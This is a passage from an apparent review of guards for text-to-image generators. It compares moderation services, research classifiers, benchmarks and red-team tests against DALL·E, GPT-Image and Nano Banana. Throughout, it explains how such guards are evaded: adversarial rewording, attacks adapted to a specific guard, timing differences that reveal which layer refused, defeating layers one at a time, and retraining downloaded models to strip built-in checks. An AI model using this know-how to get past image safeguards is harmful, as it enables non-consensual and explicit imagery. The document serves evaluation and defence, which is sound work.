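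The change is particularly large for sexual content. Under the original labels, 17.7% of the prompts, or roughly 830, were sexual. The annotators classed only 122 prompts as sexual, so at most about 15% of the original 830 meet their standard. OpenAI's service passed 91% of the 830 in the SafeGuider paper, and it may have been right about most of them. It caught 69.7% of the prompts that the annotators had confirmed as sexual, which came from I2P and several other sources.

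However, the annotators judged the wording of the prompts, and I2P was created because innocent wording can produce inappropriate pictures. In tests by Qi and colleagues, an unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced unsafe content for 60.26% of the sexual I2P prompts, according to an automatic nudity detector. The single label may also hide overlap between categories, since a prompt for a nude in the style of a living artist could be labelled as copyright. The services' misses on I2P are probably a mixture of correct decisions and real failures, and the published figures don't separate the two.

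The new labels also put a limit on what a good AUROC on I2P can mean. Suppose a perfect guard scores every truly harmful prompt above every harmless one, and can't tell the 36.3% from the harmless prompts in the control group. Its AUROC on the full collection would be:

0.637 × 1 + 0.363 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82

GuardT2I's value is 0.926, which is above the limit, and OpenAI's is only slightly above it at 0.846. If the annotators are right, GuardT2I must be responding to something besides harm, such as the way people write prompts for image generators. If they are wrong, it may be detecting harm that the wording hides.

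Researchers still use the original labels. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025), which compares its own detector with omni-moderation and several research guards, counts all 4,703 prompts as unsafe. A checker that flagged every prompt would therefore get a perfect detection rate.

### Prompts passed and pictures produced

Qi and colleagues compare the moderation services with concept erasure by counting the prompts the services let through and the unsafe images generated after erasure. By these measures, attack success rates on the sexual I2P prompts are 91.00% for OpenAI's service and 32.44% for the erasure method ESD.

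A system with no guard would score 100% by the first definition, whereas the unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored only 60.26% by the second. If OpenAI's service screened prompts for that generator, and the prompts it passed were as likely to produce nudity as those it blocked, the attack success rate would be about 0.91 × 60.26% ≈ 55%. ESD would still do better, but by a much smaller margin. The estimate is rough, partly because the test of ESD used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

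Comparisons are more reliable when the guard wins. OpenAI's service missed 25.93% of the sexual Ring-A-Bell prompts, while ESD allowed unsafe pictures for 84.77%. A missed prompt may not produce an unsafe picture, so counting pictures instead could only lower the OpenAI figure. The guard's lead on this set is therefore real.

### Tests by the guards' own authors

GuardT2I has the best average in its own paper, and SafeGuider has the lowest miss rate on every set in its own. CSTI has the highest detection rate in 37 of the 40 comparisons in its paper. *PromptSafe* (2025) presents a competing defence that adds a learned vector to the prompt. It reports unsafe output in 2.36% of cases for its own defence, compared with 6.22% for PromptGuard and 8.33% for SafeGuider.

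A team can get such results without cheating, because it picks training data that resembles its test data, knows how to set its own threshold, and runs the competing guards with their default settings. The retests of GuardT2I show how much these choices can affect the results. They also give some reason to expect that SafeGuider's margin over the commercial services would shrink in an independent test, especially on harmless prompts that aren't captions.

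Jin and colleagues had no guard of their own in the comparison, so their results for the commercial services are the most trustworthy of the three papers'. But they left out GuardT2I, SafeGuider and Latent Guard, so none of the papers neutrally tests such guards against a commercial service. The evidence that research guards detect more attacks than the services at a similar false alarm rate therefore comes from researchers who built one of these guards.

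Results for the products now on sale are even scarcer. None of the three papers tested Azure AI Content Safety, for example. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) again reported few false alarms and many misses for OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition, but it tested them on generated pictures rather than prompts. An operator choosing a prompt checker today would probably learn more from testing every candidate on a few thousand of its own users' prompts, labelled by hand, than from any of the published averages. It could set each candidate's threshold to allow the same number of false alarms.

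## Weaknesses that external guards share

An operator that tests several guards on its own users' prompts can pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes, but even the best guard will share some weaknesses with the rest. A guard can interpret a prompt differently from the generator, fail to detect a new kind of attack, or have no rule against a particular harm. If users can download the generator, they can also run it without the guard.

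### Different readings of the same prompt

A prompt checker has to predict what the generator will draw, but many checkers have no access to the generator's own encoding of the prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this the filter-generator discrepancy, since the two components process the same prompt for different purposes and represent it differently.

CLIP may associate the name of a painter known mainly for nudes with nudity, while a classifier trained on web comments may miss the connection. Wang and colleagues argue that general text classifiers are poorly suited to image generators for this reason. In their tests, Azure AI Content Safety flagged 99.2% of a set of mostly hateful posts from 4chan but only 11.8% of the milder I2P prompts. OpenAI's service flagged 82.0% and 2.4%, respectively. These gaps probably overstate the problem, because many I2P prompts are harmless.

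The same prompt can also be risky with one generator and fairly safe with another. Zhang and colleagues ran the 6,432 prompts in their benchmark, T2I-RiskyPrompt, through eight open generators. They made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as risky if their detector flagged at least one. Among prompts about illegal trade, 52.6% were risky with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 91.6% with Stable Diffusion 3. Among explicit sexual prompts, 97.6% were risky with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 20.8% with PixArt-alpha, whose developers seem to have suppressed such content.

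The rate, averaged over all kinds of harm, rose from 79.0% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92.3% with Stable Diffusion 3. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues selected the prompts by testing them on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux and dropping those that didn't produce the intended content. But HiDream, which wasn't used in the selection, reached 90.3%. A threshold that worked well with an old generator may therefore be too lenient for its successor, even if the guard and the prompts stay the same.

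A guard may also support fewer languages than the generator it protects. Microsoft has tested its text checkers in at most eight languages, whereas Qwen, the text encoder in some recent generators, supports many more. A checker has little basis for classifying a prompt in a language it doesn't support, even though the generator may process that prompt correctly.

The checker and the generator can also have different length limits. Text beyond CLIP's 77 positions has no effect on the picture, so a checker that reads the whole prompt may refuse it because of a word the generator would have ignored. A checker that stops reading before the generator does is worse, because it can't judge the end of the prompt.

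There is much less published evidence on languages and prompt length than on encoders, but operators can deal with both quite easily by testing the guard in every language they accept and capping prompts at the length it can process.

When a guard's text encoder differs from the generator's, the best solution so far is for the guard to read the generator's embedding, as SafeGuider and AEIOU do. The guard still has to suit the encoder. For example, Wang and colleagues got the best results from the later layers of T5 but the middle layers of CLIP. An image checker avoids encoder mismatch entirely.

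### Attacks from an unfamiliar family

A guard trained on one family of attacks may learn what those attacks look like rather than what makes them harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind several filters. MMA-Diffusion did well against a keyword list, which had no entries for the tokens it computes, but was the least successful of the five against NSFW-Text-Classifier. The most successful attacks against that classifier used a language model to rewrite the request. Testing with MMA-Diffusion alone would have made the classifier look better than it was and missed its main weakness.

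Embedding-based guards can be just as uneven across attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Latent Guard flagged 77.5% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, 63.6% of P4D prompts and 24.3% of SneakyPrompt prompts.

Researchers can test how a guard handles unfamiliar attacks by leaving those attacks out of its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one version of AEIOU with adversarial prompts and one without, then tested both on five attack sets. One set comes from JPA, an attack that searches for alternative wordings.

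| Attack set | Flagged, trained with adversarial prompts | Flagged, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| SneakyPrompt | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 100% |
| JPA | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| P4D | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The difference never exceeds one percentage point. This is good evidence that AEIOU doesn't just memorise particular attacks, and that the encoder represents these prompts more like openly harmful ones than like photo captions.

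A guard's results on the five attack sets are weaker evidence of how it will handle new attacks. Wang and colleagues observe that current attacks mainly target the text encoder, so the five sets are not independent tests. Some of the sets are also small. Most of the percentages reported for Ring-A-Bell are consistent with a set of 103 prompts, and a guard that catches all 103 could still miss about 3% of similar prompts.

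The bigger problem is that the fixed MMA-Diffusion prompts were not written to get past AEIOU. The guard's standard version missed about 0.1% of them, but when Wang and colleagues adapted the same attack to the guard, it succeeded on 28 of 100 requests. GuardT2I and SafeGuider also let more prompts through when attacks were adapted to them.

Fixed test sets overstate safety because they measure how often a guard fails on a given prompt, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose a guard misses 1% of the rewordings of a forbidden request. If the misses were independent, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Rewordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the real chance could be much lower, but it would usually be well above 1%. A service can make such searches harder by suspending accounts after repeated refusals,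 but that doesn't stop an attacker who can search offline with a copy of the guard.

The most practical response is to retrain the guard on the attacks that beat it. For AEIOU, retraining on 25 successful prompts cut the adapted attack's success rate to 6%. The adapted attack also needed nearly 50 GB of graphics memory, compared with less than 10 GB for the ordinary version. Home computers don't usually have that much, but anyone can rent a machine that does.

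However, each of the 25 prompts counted 50 times in training, making them equivalent to 1,250 ordinary prompts. About a quarter of the full collection is harmful, so the original 2,000 training prompts probably included around 500 harmful ones. The new prompts therefore outweighed the other harmful prompts by more than two to one, and the retrained guard may be fitted closely to this one attack. If the 25 prompts came from the same 100 requests as the final test, part of the improvement also comes from the guard having seen some of those requests in training. A more convincing test would use new requests and a different family of attacks, and would check that the guard hadn't got worse at recognising ordinary prompts.

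### Harms outside the policy

A guard can recognise what a picture shows and still let it through because its policy doesn't forbid that content. Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt partly to expose such gaps. They compared the usage policies of four image generators and three large technology companies, and derived six risk categories with 14 subcategories. They then collected 12,251 prompts, rewrote them for clarity, removed near-duplicates, and had people check the labels and the resulting pictures.

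The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture in tests of four filters placed in front of or behind Stable Diffusion 1.4: a keyword list, NSFW-Text-Classifier, an image detector from the research group LAION, and the image checker Q16.

| Subcategory | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | LAION detector | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
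| Borderline pornography | 92.3% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Weapons and conflicts | 84.6% | 22.2% | 11.0% | 81.6% | 36.5% | 18.1% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Terrifying content | 85.2% | 22.1% | 27.6% | 83.7% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Other disturbing content | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% | 78.9% | 36.9% | 26.2% |
| Drug crimes | 74.1% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.0% |
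| Illegal trade | 52.6% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.5% | 0.9% |
| Theft and robbery | 72.7% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 68.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Other illegal content | 64.1% | 27.9% | 27.9% | 62.8% | 46.3% | 11.3% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 3.0% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
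| Political metaphor | 88.6% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 88.3% | 59.5% | 14.7% |

The LAION detector works well on pornography but detects almost nothing in other categories. Q16 shows nearly the opposite pattern, performing best on blood and other disturbing content. The text classifier blocks almost all explicit pornography but lets through most prompts for logos and cartoon characters.

The keyword list's results are surprisingly good for such a simple filter, but they overstate how well it would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues explain in the supplement that they built the list from the benchmark's own prompts. For most subcategories they took the 20 most frequent risky words, and for politicians, logos and cartoon characters they took every name that appeared. An operator can't do this for prompts it hasn't received yet. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false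 alarms.

Some of the figures also conflict. According to the supplement, the keyword list catches 99.8% of the prompts for political figures, so at most 0.2% could still produce a risky picture, not 17.8%. The two tests may have used different versions of the list. The 11.0% for weapons with only the text classifier is also doubtful, because all four filters together left 18.1%, and they should never let through more than one of them does alone. The large differences between subcategories are still informative, but the smaller ones are not very reliable.

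Even a complete list of categories would not settle what counts as harm. Under the benchmark's definitions, any picture that shows a political leader or criticises someone through political symbols is risky, and bloody content includes medical pictures. An operator that enforced these definitions literally would refuse newspaper cartoons and anatomy diagrams, so some of the filters' apparent failures are decisions many operators would want.

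Whether a picture is harmful often depends on facts outside it. A realistic picture of two politicians shaking hands can illustrate an article or support a false report, depending on the caption someone adds later. The person who asks for a logo may own it. Whether a sale of firearms is illegal depends on the local law and the seller's licence.

An experiment in the supplement suggests that more specific instructions can help with part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, whether pictures were risky. They gave it either a general definition of the category or a description of particular risky elements to look for.

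| Subcategory | Detected with a general definition | Detected with a specific description |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal trade | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Other illegal content | 8.2% | 89.9% |
| Logos | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Cartoon characters | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Average of all 14 | 71.0% | 91.8% |

The model could evidently detect the relevant objects when a description specified what to look for. But people wrote the descriptions after examining pictures made from the same prompt, so an operator couldn't use this method on new requests. The figures also seem to cover only risky pictures, so they don't show how often a specific description would cause a false alarm.

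It would be more realistic to write several concrete rules for each category, such as "shows a recognisable company logo", than one general definition. Zhu and colleagues used separate conditions much like this to detect forged documents and similar pictures. None of the 14 subcategories in T2I-RiskyPrompt is named for forged documents, so a guard could do well on the benchmark and still allow a fake bank statement.

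Even with specific rules, some facts are still missing, so for harms that depend on consent, ownership or later use, the operator has to decide which mistakes it prefers. It might, for example, refuse all realistic pictures of candidates before an election and accept that this blocks some honest illustrations.

### Guards that users can remove

An external guard protects a hosted service because the operator controls the software. Someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer can remove the guard, however accurate it is. *Patronus* cites a 2022 forum tutorial advertised in its title as a five-second way to remove Stable Diffusion's filter.

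*Patronus* proposes building the check into the image decoder, the component that turns the generator's internal result into pixels. Without a decoder there is no picture, so a user can't simply delete it. The method retrains the decoder to draw harmless pictures as usual and to produce a nearly black image when the internal result represents something unsafe. Slightly simplified, this training minimises:

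L = a · MSE(D(s), s) + b · MSE(V(D(u)), V(black))

MSE is the mean squared error, and D(s) and D(u) are the decoder's outputs for a safe picture s and an unsafe picture u. V is the set of features that an image-recognition network extracts from a picture, and a and b are weights. The first term rewards accurate copies of safe pictures. The second rewards outputs whose features resemble those of a black picture. This requirement is looser than making every pixel exactly black, and it interferes less with ordinary pictures.

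The formula uses the internal representations of existing pictures, but those a generator produces from a prompt differ somewhat. *Patronus* therefore also trains the decoder on representations the generator produced from captions of safe and unsafe pictures.

That still leaves the risk that someone retrains the decoder on unsafe pictures until it draws them again. The second stage of the method prepares for this by simulating the attack during training:

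L = γ · R(φ(θ)) + λ · B(θ)

Here θ is the model's current weights, and φ(θ) is the weights of a copy that a simulated attacker has retrained for 20 steps. R measures how far the copy's output for unsafe pictures is from black, and B measures the damage to harmless pictures. Suppose two decoders both black out an unsafe picture at first. After the simulated attack, the first still does (R = 0.1), but the second recovers most of the picture (R = 0.9). If they are equally good at harmless pictures, the training favours the first. *Patronus* applies the same procedure to the network that removes noise, so the protection doesn't depend on the decoder alone.

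The results against ordinary adversarial prompts are very good. Four people judged five pictures per prompt, and an attack counted as successful if any picture was unsafe. The success rate fell from 40% to 3% on the sexual I2P prompts, from 47% to 3% on SneakyPrompt and from 85% to 1% on MMA-Diffusion. The false positive rate was 1%, though the harmless prompts were again photo captions.

Protection against retraining is more limited. With 200 pictures and captions, ESD failed after about two retraining steps and SafeGen, another method that changes the generator, failed after about ten. *Patronus* withstood attackers who used fewer than 2,000 samples and 500 steps. With more, it began to fail and occasionally produced unsafe pictures. According to the paper, this means attackers need 10 times as much data and 25 times as much computation.

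This is an improvement, but from a very low base. Retraining a model of this size for 500 steps probably takes hours rather than weeks on one graphics card. More importantly, only one person needs to succeed, because they can publish the retrained model for everyone else to download. The method also can't protect a model whose original version is already public, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the paper uses as its baseline.

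A built-in check is hard to update for the same reason it is hard to remove. The main version of *Patronus* covers pornography. A further test on weapons and suggestive pictures suggests the method works for other content, but the developer has to choose that content before release. If a new kind of harm appears later, the developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. Users with legitimate needs, such as medical illustrators, can't relax the policy either.

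### What operators can repair

The operator of a hosted service can repair some of these weaknesses by updating the guard. Even a simple update can be effective when the harmful content can be listed by name. Zhang and colleagues' keyword list included every cartoon character in the benchmark, which gave it an unfair advantage, and it reduced the share of prompts that produced a risky picture from 82.6% to 3.0%.

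The MMA-Diffusion attack could often get past the keyword list, so the operator also needs guards that check something other than the prompt's words. With all four filters combined, an average of 8.9% of prompts still produced risky pictures, compared with 11.9% with the keyword list alone. Combining the filters helped most where they missed different prompts. For other illegal content, for example, the rate was 27.9% with the best single filter and 11.3% with all four.

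Adding filters does little if they all fail to cover the same category. For logos, the text classifier cut the share of prompts that produced risky pictures by 11.0 percentage points, Q16 cut it by 1.7 and the LAION detector did not reduce it. Even if the classifier and Q16 never caught the same prompt, at least 61% of the logo prompts would still have produced risky pictures with all three filters in place. Only the keyword list covered company names, and an operator without such a list would have gained more from writing one than from installing a fourth general-purpose filter.

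## Combined layers and commercial products under test

Many commercial services run a prompt checker and an image checker in sequence, so their protection also depends on how often both checks make the same errors.

### Multiplying the miss rates

When Jin and colleagues tested checkers separately, GPT-4o mini missed 16.05% of harmful prompts and Multihead Detector missed 46.48% of harmful pictures. The chance that a harmful request gets past both is:

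P(both miss) = P(prompt checker misses) · P(image checker misses, given that the prompt checker missed)

If the errors are independent, the second factor is the image checker's ordinary miss rate, and the combined miss rate is 0.1605 × 0.4648 ≈ 0.0746, or about 7.5%. This is much lower than the miss rate of either checker alone. However, combining the checkers also increases false alarms. GPT-4o mini flagged 13.8% of harmless prompts and Multihead Detector flagged 4.2% of harmless pictures, so together they would refuse about 1 − 0.862 × 0.958 ≈ 17.4% of harmless requests.

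The two miss rates come from different test sets, so they don't show how much the errors overlap. Depending on the overlap, between 0% and 16.05% of harmful requests could get past both checkers. If GPT-4o mini missed only the kinds of prompts that the image checker also misses, such as those for logos in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the second check would stop none of them.

The 7.5% is an average over a fixed set of requests, but an attacker deliberately breaks the independence by discarding the wordings that fail and keeping the ones that work. If each attempt had an independent 7.5% chance, finding a wording that passes both checkers would take about 13 attempts on average. A prompt checker that passed this wording once will usually pass it again, so the bypass rate for the prompts that attackers end up using could be close to 100%.

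### An end-to-end test

Jin and colleagues also tested this pair of checkers together, on 400 harmful requests, 50 from each of eight categories. They disguised the requests with five attacks. One of these, PGJ, uses a language model to reword the requests, as DACA does. They used GPT-4o to classify the resulting pictures as harmful or not. The table gives the range of results across seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux.1.

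| Attack | Got past both checkers | Got past both and produced a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54.0–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% |

DACA and PGJ got past both checkers about seven times as often as the estimated 7.5%, but most of the resulting images were harmless. As in the DACA example at the start, the rewording that satisfied the prompt checker had also mostly removed the forbidden content. The image checker was right to pass harmless images, so a high bypass rate here is weak evidence of how well that checker works.

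The highest success rate, 8.25%, is close to the 7.5% estimate only by coincidence. The estimate assumes that every request that gets past the prompt checker still produces a harmful picture, which was clearly untrue of DACA and PGJ.

For the other three attacks, the bypass and success rates are identical for every generator. Taken literally, this means every prompt that got past both checkers produced a harmful picture, in all 21 combinations of attack and generator. That is hard to believe, particularly as only 30% to 47% of SneakyPrompt's pictures matched the original request. Perhaps the team recorded a bypass for these attacks only when the picture was harmful. If so, only the success rates can be compared across all five attacks.

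The success rates fell by at most half a percentage point when people checked them. None rose, so the annotators probably reviewed only images that GPT-4o had already classified as harmful, and the count would still exclude any harmful images that GPT-4o missed.

The table gives little support to the paper's description of older generators as more vulnerable. DACA had its highest bypass rate with the fairly recent HunyuanDiT, and SneakyPrompt did better on Flux.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. There is a larger gap between using a single attack and trying all five on the same request, as a persistent attacker could. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, trying all five would have worked for between 8.25% and 26.25% of the requests, depending on how much the successes overlapped.

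### Mapping the layers of DALL·E from outside

Jin and colleagues knew what each layer was because they chose the checkers themselves, but users of a commercial service usually don't have this information. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, tried to work out the layers of two earlier OpenAI generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, by comparing which prompts each system refused and how long it took to respond. Differences in response time can reveal where in the pipeline a filter stops a request.

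They concluded that DALL·E 2 relied on conventional filters, such as a blocklist and a check for similarity to sensitive content. In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrote each prompt before the generator received it. The rewriting added detail, which improved the pictures, but the language model could also refuse a request or quietly soften it. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* reports that early pictures of people tended to show young white women, so the company also tuned the rewriting to ask for more diverse people.

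Villa and colleagues sent 84 adversarial prompts to both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 to check whether the newer system had inherited the old filters. Both accepted 47 and both refused 18, but DALL·E 2 alone refused 8 and DALL·E 3 alone refused 11. DALL·E 3's rewriting might have made the 8 prompts that only DALL·E 2 refused acceptable before they reached an old filter. To test this, the team gave DALL·E 2 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted, and it refused 23. An identical filter placed after the rewriting would have stopped those 23 in DALL·E 3 as well.

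They measured softening with OpenAI's moderation service, which at the time gave 11 category scores for a text. If O is the list of scores for the original prompt and R the list for the rewritten one, the change in strength is:

change = (‖R‖ − ‖O‖) / ‖O‖ × 100%

The bars denote the length of the list, treated as a vector. Suppose the original prompt scores 0.8 for violence, 0.6 for hate and 0 for everything else, so its length is 1.0. If the rewritten prompt scores 0.4 and 0.3, its length is 0.5 and the change is −50%. A second measure, the cosine similarity of the two lists, is 1 because the themes are the same and only their strength has changed.

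This measures only the wording of the prompt. The moderation service would rate a prompt much milder if euphemisms replaced its explicit words, even if the generated image showed the same wounds. To show that softening prompts protects anyone, a test would have to compare the images generated from the original and rewritten prompts.

The rewriting layer also introduced a mismatch that Villa and colleagues could exploit, because the language model and the CLIP encoder behind it handled negated phrases differently. They also found gaps in less common languages, using 3,402 prompts in 27 languages. Companies have since replaced both generators, so these gaps may no longer exist, but any service that puts a language model in front of a separate text encoder could have the same kind of mismatch.

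The response times can reveal which layer refused a request, which lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. At the miss rates in the first example, passing the prompt checker takes about 6.2 attempts on average, and passing the image checker takes about 2.2 more. The total is 8.4 attempts instead of 13.4, as long as the changes made for the second checker don't trigger the first. A service can reduce this advantage by making all refusals look alike and take equally long.

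### Layers in current products

OpenAI's current image service, ChatGPT Images 2.5, checks the request, everything that enters the generator and the finished picture, as described at the start. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, one of the system's two models, and the share of unsafe pictures that the previous version, Images 2.0, showed.

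| Kind of request | Flare: safe picture | Flare: blocked | Flare: unsafe picture shown | Images 2.0: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 89.5% | 10.1% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Wrongdoing | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

The checks stop most sexual requests, while most requests in the other categories end in a safe picture, so the last two Flare columns together give a better idea of how well the checks work. Of all sexual requests, 85.54% did not end in a safe picture. This includes the 1.04% where an unsafe picture reached the user, or about 1.2% of that group. For wrongdoing, 12.67% of requests did not end in a safe picture, and an unsafe picture reached the user in 3.27%, or about 26% of that group. The checks seem much weaker on wrongdoing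 than the overall failure rate of 3.27% suggests.

The differences between the two versions are small and may be due to chance, as OpenAI acknowledges. The percentages for sexual requests are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, so the drop from 2.07% to 1.04% is probably a drop from four unsafe pictures to two. The card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, unlike the company's earlier report on the GPT-4o generator.

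Google's current image model in Gemini is Nano Banana 2.1, which TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* describes as an upgrade that most Gemini users should already have. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) write in *RISE*, a preprint from the AI security company White Circle, that the previous model, Nano Banana 2, combines a prompt classifier, a check on the finished picture, and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content, as OpenAI's products do. But they also describe commercial pipelines as undisclosed and frequently updated, so this is an outsider's account.

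Developers who use OpenAI's image models through the API can also choose between two moderation levels. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, the default is much stricter than the other. A result for one setting therefore doesn't apply to the other.

### White Circle's tests

White Circle attacked these products with an automated system that searches for approaches that work, then reuses the best ones. The company has a commercial interest in the results. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) reports that White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, wants governments to require independent safety tests, a requirement that could bring work to companies like his.

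The main test concerned female nudity, which all the products prohibit. The system requested three pictures for each prompt, and the attack counted as successful if people judged at least one of them an explicit violation rather than a borderline case. The success rates for the other categories are estimates, except for self-injury on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues calculated these estimates by multiplying the success rate from an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the share of its positive verdicts that people had confirmed in a sample.

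| Kind of picture | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 did best on nudity, but the estimates suggest about a fifth of the prompts for graphic violence succeeded. These estimates are much less reliable than the nudity figures. The annotators agreed less often about the other categories, a single annotator labelled some of the samples, and the attack on DALL·E 3 used a different language model for violence and self-injury. All the annotators came from the team that wrote the paper.

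In the nudity test, 13.3% of prompts to DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, produced at least one violation in three pictures. Between 4.4% and 13.3% of the pictures were therefore violations, depending on how many each successful prompt produced. Press reports have simplified this result. Infobae writes that OpenAI's generators produced explicit pictures in 13% of attempts, but the figure covers only DALL·E 3 and is a share of prompts rather than pictures.

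The rates also come from an attacking system that had already settled on its best approaches. During the earlier search, the confirmed rates were 5.2% for DALL·E 3, 5.7% for Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% for GPT-Image-2. The later stage had a budget of 1,500 pictures per product, or at most 500 prompts, so the 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 represents about 16 successful prompts.

Automatic judges would have given very different results. Gemini alone put the rate for DALL·E 3 at 24.4%, nearly twice the rate people confirmed. NudeNet, which several studies in earlier sections used as their judge, found only 8% of the confirmed violations from DALL·E 3 and 24% of those from GPT-Image-2. These pictures had already passed the companies' filters, so they were probably harder to recognise than pictures from an unguarded Stable Diffusion. NudeNet's low detection rate here therefore doesn't invalidate the earlier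 studies, but it does make NudeNet a poor choice for testing commercial products.

In the same paper, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt and two other published attacks on DALL·E 3, and human reviewers confirmed no violations. RPG-RT, an attack with a published success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3, produced 3 violating pictures in 990, according to Gemini. White Circle was comparing these attacks with its own and describes its versions of them as best efforts, so they may have been weaker than the originals. Still, attacks that work on an open generator often seem to fail on a commercial one.

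To isolate the effect of a single layer, the team put OpenAI's moderation service around the open generator FLUX.2 and changed only the sexual-content score at which the service blocked a picture. Two trained attacks succeeded for 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures at a lenient threshold of 0.85, and for none at a strict threshold of 0.05. This supports the earlier suggestion that customers of this service could stop far more by lowering its thresholds, although the experiment doesn't show how many harmless pictures the strict setting would block. White Circle's own attack still reached 3.9% on this system, apparently at the strict threshold, but that figure is a share of prompts, with three pictures each, rather than a share of pictures.

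### Newer generators with higher rates

White Circle also tested new generators that OpenAI and Google released after the original tests. EURweb, citing the outlet Startup Fortune, gives attack success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. The preprint confirms the figures for their predecessors, 9.47% and 3.27% respectively, but its main results cover only those older products, so the newer figures come only from press reports for now. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* also reports higher rates for the new generators, without giving numbers, and adds that neither company had responded to questions about the results.

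Both rates are more than double those of the previous versions. White Circle suggests that more capable generators may be better at following unusual instructions, or that the companies put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. Watson points out that neither explanation has been proven.

The attack may also have improved. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that approaches found on one product can give the search a head start on another. If White Circle used what it had learned from the older generators, its attack on the newer ones was better prepared. The search also involves chance, so one run may find a much better approach than the next. Running the same attack several times on the old and new versions, from the same starting point, would separate these explanations.

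OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite, with unsafe pictures for 1.04% of sexual requests on Flare and 2.07% on Images 2.0. Both sets of results can be correct because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle's attack adapted to each product and had three chances per prompt. The adaptive test is more relevant to determined attackers, but it needs confirmation from a team with no commercial interest in the result. White Circle plans to publish its attack code, which would help, but it is withholding the successful prompts.

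### Image editors without effective guards

Many people who want forbidden pictures can get them without an attack. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics reported on nine popular image editors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*, the researchers uploaded a picture of a woman who doesn't exist and asked directly for a topless version with the same face and pose. Seven of the nine editors complied.

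A second article, IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, describes the nine as models, but the first calls them Spaces, which are web pages that run a model for visitors. The operator of a Space, unlike the publisher of a model's files, controls what runs there, so these image-editing tools could have had a working prompt checker and image checker. AI Forensics found that few showed any sign of checking the output, and that Hugging Face left such safeguards to the developers, although its rules ban sexual pictures made without consent.

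The researchers also set up fake editors that recorded requests without producing pictures. The editors received more than 1,000 prompts and uploads in seven days, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% tried to undress or sexualise the person shown, and about 6.7% involved apparent minors. People who visit an unknown image editor may not be typical of all users. Many of them made these requests in plain words, however, so even a simple word list would probably have caught some. For these services, putting a basic guard on every page would therefore achieve more than putting a better guard on a few pages.

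### What outside tests leave open

An outside tester usually sees only the final picture or refusal, not what each layer did. When a violating picture comes back, every layer meant to stop it has failed, and the tester can't tell which one came closest to working. A refusal doesn't show which layer blocked the request. If the prompt checker stops nearly everything, the image checker is hardly tested, and it could be very weak without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI's table has a similar limitation because it combines all the blocks in one column.

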